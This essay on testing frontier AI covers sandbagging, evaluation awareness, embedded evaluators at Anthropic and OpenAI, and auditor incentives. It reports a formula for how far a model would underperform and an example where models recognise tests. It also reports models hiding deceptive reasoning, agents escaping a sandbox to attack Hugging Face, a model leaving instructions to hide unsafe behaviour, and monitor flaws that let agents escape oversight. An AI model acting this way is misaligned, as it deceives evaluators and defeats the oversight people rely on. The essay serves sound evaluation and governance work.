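Even a developer that hides nothing may not know how dangerous its model is. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call "sandbagging".

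Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory on this asymmetry, which they sum up by saying that capabilities can be "concealed but not counterfeited". A strong model can imitate a weak one, but a weak model can't imitate a strong one. (This holds only if the test is sound. A model that has memorised leaked answers can look more capable than it is.)

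Whether tests can still separate safe models from dangerous ones depends on how capability and alignment are related. Suppose a company gives a model more freedom the better it scores. If more capable models are also better aligned, this works well, because a capable model gains by showing what it can do and a weak one can't copy it. In the paper's model, the company then does as well as if it had known everything about the AI from the start.

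If more capable models are worse aligned, the company would like to restrict any model that scores highly. A capable, badly aligned model would then do better to score low and receive the freedom meant for weak models. Bergemann and colleagues find that testing is futile in this case, and the company can do no better than give every model the same permissions. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which of the two situations applies.

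Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, works out how far a model would hold back. Let η be the score it could achieve and *a* the score it does achieve. Holding back costs it (η − *a*)²/2, so each further point costs more than the last. Let *B* be the value to the model of being deployed, and δ the discount because deployment comes later. Each point on the test lowers the chance of deployment by ν, but only if the score is put to use, which happens with probability ω. The model does best by scoring

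*a* = η − δ*B*ων

or zero, if this is negative. Suppose a model could score 80, δ*B* is 1,000, and each point lowers its chance of deployment by one percentage point. Holding back one more point is then worth 10 to the model, so it holds back 10 points and scores 70. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will use the score, it holds back 5 points and scores 75. If the score has no consequences, it scores 80.

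A result therefore becomes less accurate as more depends on it. A regulator that blocks every model above a certain score gives models the strongest reason to underperform. An evaluator that only reports its results may get more accurate scores, but this advantage disappears if the developer or the government bases its decision on the report. Tian's formula is theoretical and does not show that any real model values deployment. In the theory, an evaluator who knew how much a model valued deployment could add back the points the model lost by underperforming, but nobody can measure that value in a real model.

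A developer that would rather not find a danger can get a similarly low score by not trying hard to bring out everything the model can do.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode.

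A system can come to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The experimenters wanted to weed out organisms that copied themselves too quickly, so they measured the copying rate in certain test periods. The organisms could not know they were being tested, but selection favoured those that copied themselves slowly in the test periods and quickly the rest of the time.

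Language models can sometimes work out that they are being tested, and say so in their reasoning. In one test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning it planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. This is not very reassuring, because its correct answers apparently depended on its suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo Research raised a related concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely deceived anyone in tests, because the model could have been honest or could have recognised that it was in a test.

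In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues called models' scores on benchmarks of this kind of awareness "not particularly impressive", but expected the scores to rise steadily. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the 2025 scores probably understate the problem in late 2026.

### What awareness does to a test

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to work out how much a test can reveal. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes insecure code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it aims to give users insecure code without their noticing.

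The result depends on what a misaligned assistant can tell about its situation. The 1% in the third row is an invented figure.

| The misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Insecure programs in 10,000 uses, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes insecure code 1% of the time | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plans ahead but cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 |
| Sees an unmistakable sign of real use in 1% of real tasks, and never in tests | 100% | 100 |
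| Always recognises a test | 100% | 10,000 |

The assistant in the first row does not plan, so the tests almost certainly catch it. In the second row, the assistant chooses the rate *p* at which it writes insecure code. Writing more of it does more damage after release but makes the company more likely to notice beforehand. The assistant therefore picks the *p* that maximises

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *p*

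which is about one in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 50% to about 27%, which is some evidence of safety but not much.

Running 10,000 tests would not make the company more likely to catch this assistant, because it would respond by writing insecure code only once in 10,000 tasks and would still pass 37% of the time. But the customers would then receive about one insecure program instead of 10. More testing limits the damage from a model that can't recognise tests, even if it doesn't make the model easier to catch.

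That benefit disappears in the third row. The assistant writes secure code unless it is sure that the task is real, so it passes no matter how many tests the company runs. It needs to recognise only one real task in 100 to do this. Adding more tests of the same kind achieves nothing, so the evaluator would do best to make the tests more like real use.

The model leaves out much that matters in practice. It assumes that the evaluator recognises every piece of insecure code and treats a single one as proof of misalignment. Real AI systems make innocent mistakes, so rejecting a system for one error would rule out nearly all of them, but tolerating errors could mean missing deliberate harm. Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as illustrations and warn against taking the numbers as a description of reality.

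### Why training records and internals help

If a model can choose how to behave in a test, an evaluator needs evidence that the model does not control, such as the developer's training records. A poor score in biology would look suspicious if the training data contained a lot of specialist material on pathogens. So would a score that rose steadily in earlier versions of the model and then dropped just before release. Either result could have an innocent explanation, such as safety training that worked, and those records would help the evaluator check whether that explanation is right.

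Training records also affect how much an evaluator should trust a model's written reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning showed signs of deception. The model eventually learned to hide those signs but continued the bad behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the reasoning and didn't know about the penalties would probably have found it reassuring.

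Access to a model's internals gives the evaluator evidence beyond the model's test answers. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the model was not showing, and researchers have used measurements of internal activity to look for sandbagging. These methods would be particularly useful in the situation where Bergemann and colleagues find ordinary testing futile, because the evaluator would no longer depend on a capable model showing its ability in tests.

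Kovařík and colleagues point out that an advanced model might learn to mislead people who examine its internals, though this is probably harder than passing a standard benchmark. The risk is greater if the developer uses the same examination in training, because this may teach the model to avoid detection. An evaluator would therefore want to know which detection methods the developer had already trained against, and to keep some of its own methods private.

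Deeper access can give an evaluator information the developer already has, but sometimes neither understands the model well enough, and access lets the evaluator look for an answer the developer doesn't have.

### What access costs

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. A person with access to gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect a model's output, may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

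Leaks could harm the public as well as the developer. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. A version of the model without safety training is even more dangerous, because anyone who obtained it could use it directly. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to help with a cyberattack.

Evaluators can cause harm by accident too. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most of its work around the start of October. By then it had tightened control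 of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

Several organisations had similar incidents, so keeping all tests in-house would not remove this danger. But each additional organisation that runs a dangerous model needs its own precautions. Some precautions may also make a test less useful. For example, a model cut off from most of the internet may behave less like a real attacker's model and may recognise the test more easily.

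Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators access through a controlled connection. They can also have evaluators work on site, as embedded evaluators do, or use temporary accounts that record what each person opens. Companies negotiating a merger use similar arrangements, in which a "clean team" sees confidential documents but takes no part in decisions where it could misuse them.

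A secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that neither side can look into freely, could keep the developer's secrets from the evaluator and stop the developer from seeing the test questions and preparing for them. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The technology must become more efficient before it can handle the largest models.

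Charnock and colleagues suggest that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that companies find today's limited access worthwhile. They might feel differently about handing over gradients and training data. Giving evaluators more time is easier to justify, because an evaluator that has a model for four weeks instead of one sees few secrets that it could not have seen in the first week. The main drawback for the developer is a possible delay to the model's release.

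## Evaluators working inside the companies

A developer that lets outside evaluators work in its offices can show them things it would be reluctant to send over the internet, such as training records and the systems that monitor its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Embedding evaluators is the main current attempt to narrow the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can check. METR did the first embedded assessment of a leading AI company in March 2026. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both made agreements with embedded evaluators, and critics had complained that OpenAI's terms fell short of what its chief executive had promised.

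### What tests of a finished model miss

Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for some of the most severe risks. Developers often use a model internally long before they release it, so a model with the wrong goals could do damage before any outsider sees it. It might try to corrupt the training of its successor.

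In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents ran on internal models, so a test scheduled for just before release would have come too late.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with access to the training records could have read those instructions, while one with only the finished model would have had to notice what was missing from its answers.

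Training records also help evaluators judge how much to trust a good test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who pointed out that outsiders need such records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown.

Apollo slightly overstates the contrast if "finished" means the final version. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* states that the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. But evaluators still can't learn how the company supervises a model by testing an early version of it.

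The best evidence for embedding evaluators comes from METR's March pilot at Anthropic, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. An agent could change a single setting to make the system misclassify its activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Because the flaw was in the monitoring system, a remote tester could have studied the same model for months without finding it.

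### What the proposal asks for

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to start with three areas: how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models have goals that their developers did not intend. They ask for the following terms:

- On access, evaluators should see whatever employees doing similar work can see. If they request anything more, the developer should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing.
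- On publication, evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. It should include their evidence, the limits of the assessment and any recommendations that the developer has not yet dealt with.
- On redaction, the developer should see each report first and may remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. The evaluators should control everything else and state whether the removals affect their conclusions.
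- On escalation, a named senior employee should be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators should take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else has failed.

Continuous evaluation has an advantage over occasional visits because a developer can't easily tidy up for evaluators who are always there. A developer that expects an inspection can tidy up beforehand, much as fund managers have rearranged their holdings before a disclosure date.

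Working on site can also make deep access safer, because the company can check what evaluators take away. But evaluators may overhear conversations or see projects unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them physically apart from such projects and making them wait before joining a competitor.

Legal risk is harder to manage. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could also order AI companies to hand over an embedded evaluator's notes. As long as embedding is voluntary, companies that agree to it may therefore face more legal risk than those that refuse.

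Charnock and colleagues mention clauses that would reassure developers by letting them withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such clauses would undo much of the proposal, because a developer that could read a draft and then withdraw would have a veto over unfavorable findings, unless the evaluators could at least announce the withdrawal.

### The first attempts

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew partly on an embedded exercise. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates.

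METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies then approved which private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies therefore controlled some of the evidence readers would need to check METR's conclusions, though they had no obvious control over the conclusions themselves.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had only two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. The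 public report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions except where noted.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, but they did not verify this, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

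The terms of this second exercise at OpenAI were less open. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The pilots are therefore good evidence that embedded evaluators can find flaws developers have missed, but much weaker evidence that the public will learn the details.

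### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could check whether developers followed their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day and spoke of "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

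Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions for credible embedding:

- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not make their pay depend on what they find.
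- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they may say where they disagree with each other or with the company.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and can publish their findings, evidence and terms of access. Redaction has a time limit and covers only a few interests, such as security and customers' data.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and the evaluators' funding would survive a quarrel.
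- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

These conditions overlap with those Charnock and colleagues ask for, but they deal more directly with disputes between the evaluator and the company. This matters because an evaluator cannot enforce a pledge made on social media.

Apollo Research also published its own terms, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, at the end of September 2026. It warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight in decisions. The letter's conditions do not require a company to act on a finding.

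### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic had become more open in the talks.

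Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

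These terms apply only to METR, which is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

SecureBio's rules do not let a developer hide unfavourable findings, but Anthropic could still keep a whole report from the public by refusing permission to publish it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

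### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's commitment came into doubt in October, when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report that Boise State Public Radio republished, does not include OpenAI's reason for the dismissals or establish that the employees' views on evaluators were the cause.

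On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research would examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR would look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again.
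- Transluce would look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would analyse them during training.

The announcement offered access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. The evaluators' own statements support him. Transluce said its work did not involve access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October, though METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

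Apollo described its terms in some detail, so one can compare them with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about covert subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | What OpenAI considers necessary to assess the claims |
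| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Anything on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; METR can criticise redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can remove confidential evidence for them |

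The difference in scope may matter more than the difference in access. An evaluator that can examine a company's practices in general can follow up on something odd, while one that has agreed to assess four claims may have to ignore it or ask the company for permission to pursue it.

OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo simply because it was unfavourable. But intellectual property at an AI company could cover much of what an evaluator would want to know about training. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer give a specific reason for each refusal, which would make overly broad claims of intellectual property easier to spot.

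Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio did not say in their reports whether OpenAI pays the other three evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He thinks Goodfire's task looks a lot like contract work.

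The disagreement became public in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had interpreted the assessment's scope as only part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

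Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether OpenAI was blocking Apollo or moving slowly. But one of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and records from a single training run could hardly settle that. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

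No developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI appears to have embedded evaluators by then. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed a voluntary White House accord in September that includes independent evaluation, but independent evaluators don't have to work inside the company.

### Finding more and publishing less

Embedding evaluators should raise the detection rate, and the pilots suggest that it does, but its effect on the reporting rate is less certain. In the earlier example of a developer that loses $10 million when a flaw becomes public, taking care is financially worthwhile only if a flaw has at least a two-thirds chance of being both found and published. An outside evaluator that finds half the flaws cannot reach that level even if it publishes every flaw it finds.

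Suppose the same evaluator moves into the company's offices and now finds 90% of the flaws. Being careful is worthwhile for the developer only if the evaluator publishes at least about 74% of what it finds. If it can publish only half, a flaw has a 45% chance of becoming public, which is lower than when the evaluator worked outside and published everything.

OpenAI's rule on staff conversations could have this effect. Suppose an evaluator finds 90 of 100 flaws. It can prove 60 of them from documents but knows about the other 30 only from employees. If OpenAI confirms half of those 30, the public hears about 75 flaws, which is enough to make care worthwhile. If OpenAI confirms none, the public hears about only 60, which is not enough.

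The right to reveal a refusal makes up for some of this loss. In Dye's theory, companies can hide bad news because customers don't know there is anything to hide. When Apollo announces that OpenAI would not confirm something, readers at least know it exists.

They still don't know why OpenAI refused. If nine out of ten refusals protect trade secrets and one hides a dangerous flaw, readers who see all ten will not be very alarmed by any of them. An evaluator that can say which refusals it considers unjustified can point readers to the one that hides the flaw. METR has the right to do this for Anthropic's redactions, but in the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not even disclose that a redaction existed.

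### Depending on the host

An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose its place in the company. Any evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation faces this threat, but an embedded one has more to lose because much of what it has learned about the company's systems is useless elsewhere. It may also come to see problems as the company's staff do, from working beside them.

Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI is some evidence against this fear, because it came less than a month after the agreements were announced. But Chen responded that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still going on. Such a response puts pressure on evaluators, and one that will soon need more access might complain in private next time.

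Employees can tell an evaluator which tests the company skipped, which testing the model would not reveal. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that interviews "help you find your blind spots". But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with something embarrassing to report would probably stay away. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages.

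OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation yet existed. It expected to deepen the relationships over time. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI had to control who talked to Apollo in the first phase, when Anthropic had announced more open terms a month earlier.

Anthropic compares its arrangement for embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Bank supervision offers a partial remedy for evaluators' incentive to please the company they assess. In the United States, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised, which gives them less reason to please it. Unlike embedded AI evaluators, bank examiners also have a legal right to be there, so the bank can't tell them to leave.

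Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a different criticism of the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The six-day investigation at OpenAI, where the AI assistants were unreliable, suggests that he is right about the volume of documents.

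The teams of outside evaluators working inside AI companies are growing. METR's first pilot took one person about 15 working days, while six people at OpenAI for four months comes to roughly 500 working days. The teams are still tiny compared with a company's own staff, but they can choose a few systems and examine them closely.

### Access is not evidence

Access lets an evaluator look for problems, but a report that it found none may mean very little. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this objection, and the article raises the question of how to make embedded evaluators' results useful.

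If Apollo finds no subversion in its assessment at OpenAI, the value of that result depends on how likely its search was to catch an attempt. Suppose that before the assessment there is a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo searches the records and finds no attempt. If its search would catch 90% of such cases, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would catch half, the chance falls only to 11%. If the company's logs left out the relevant activity, the chance would still be 20%.

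Readers therefore need to know how good the search was. Evaluators can measure this by planting fake cases of bad behaviour in the records and counting how many the search catches. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in a similar way, by trying to get past the monitors instead of just reading about them. Planted cases may differ from real ones, since a clever model might misbehave in ways that nobody thought to plant.

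Apollo partly answers the objection by proposing that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. OpenAI adopted this approach for Apollo's assessment, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. This is much more useful than a vague assurance that experts had "deep access". But the method works best for dangers the developer has already named, and one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators is to find others.

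### Whether embedding mainly serves the developer

Critics suspect that developers get more out of embedding than the public does. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI and the evaluators called the work "collaborations". It also objected that OpenAI gave each evaluator different terms and in many cases could approve the members of the evaluator's team. OpenAI also gets skilled help with its safety problems. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of the findings.

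The public shares some of this benefit. When METR tells a developer how an agent could evade its monitors, everyone is safer if the developer fixes the problem, even if the public never reads the details. Publishing them before the fix could help someone exploit the flaw. But when a company presents help with its engineering as proof of outside scrutiny, customers and governments may trust the company more without having learned anything about its risks.

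Another answer is that companies had no legal obligation to let evaluators in. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, and should also say clearly that it has not kept Altman's promise. If an evaluator refused imperfect terms, the company would have only its own tests and no evaluator inside to object to them.

Evaluators are scarce, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing to embed them in companies. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to keep other kinds of outside access when they add embedded evaluators. A developer that took in six evaluators and stopped sending its models to anyone else could end up with less scrutiny than before.

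## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can often get a false report, even where auditors risk losing their licences for lying. The strongest evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers changed the way about half of the factories got their pollution auditors. Those auditors became far more honest, and the factories polluted less.

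### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

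Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and inventing the results.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. Duflo and colleagues put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

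- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, on average 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the work and left a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

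Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. About 56% of their readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as legal, so roughly 29% of the auditors' readings were falsely reported as legal. The auditors also placed a suspiciously large share of plants just under the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. They reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

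The new system cut false reports of legal readings by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit when the true share was 14%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the legal limit under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the overall difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these plants' high readings were genuine,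 because the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and many of them apparently stayed over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. At more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

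Like independent AI evaluators, the auditors had no power to punish anybody, but their honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that had a lot to lose from a bad report. In the earlier calculation of when it is worth taking care, the new system raised the reporting rate.

### Why the parts may only work together

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts made auditors honest, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and doubted that some parts would have much effect alone.

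Suppose an AI evaluator expects to make $1 million in profit from a developer over several years, and a harsh report would cost it half of that on average. If someone rechecks 20% of its reports and always detects any false ones among them, the penalty for lying must exceed $2.5 million ($500,000 divided by 20%) to make honesty more profitable than lying. If the developer cannot choose its evaluator, a harsh report costs the evaluator no business, so a much smaller penalty is enough.

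But random assignment does not help much without the checks, because the developer could secretly pay the evaluator for a good report. And if the fee is too low to cover the work, even an evaluator with no reason to please the developer will cut corners. A high fee alone does not help either, since a dishonest evaluator can take the money without doing the work.

The evidence about the bonus for accuracy is weaker. When the bonus began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trends in the two groups. Duflo and colleagues did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump. The auditors had also been reporting higher pollution before the bonus, so it cannot explain the whole effect.

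A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package would therefore be relying on something the experiment never tested. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the full package at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken after two years, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

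### How AI testing differs from measuring pollution

AI tests can't be checked as reliably as pollution readings, which an engineer can verify by returning to the same pipe ten days later and measuring the same pollutant with the same equipment. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can help make a weapon, one may be dishonest, or one may just be better at drawing out what the model can do.

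A bonus for agreeing with the back-check could discourage good work. Suppose an evaluator uses a new method to find a rare dangerous behaviour, and a second team using standard methods misses it. The evaluator would lose its bonus even though it was right, so it would earn more by using the standard methods too.

Planted flaws, which embedded evaluators could use to test their own searches, could partly solve this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. An AI regulator could have a hidden behaviour planted in a copy of a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest mixing such test cases into evaluators' routine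 work where possible, so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

The market for AI evaluation is also much smaller. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and between 34 and 42 active audit firms in each year of the experiment. Few outside groups can test the most advanced AI systems well, so a random draw might include only two or three candidates. Each new evaluator would also need time to learn how the company works. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. During that period, a developer could not dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report, but the two would have longer to grow friendly.

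Finally, Gujarat's plants had a legal duty to submit to an audit, whereas most AI developers can legally refuse an evaluator. Even with that duty, about 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

The Gujarat auditors could measure pollution but chose not to report it, whereas an AI evaluator may be honest but too poorly equipped to find problems. To encourage better testing, a government might reward auditors for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a model to show how this reward can defeat its own purpose.

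In the model, auditors decide whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe AI company 60% of the time, and a low-quality auditor never does. The high-quality auditor loses 1 unit of money, while the low-quality auditor breaks even. The government cannot tell the two kinds apart.

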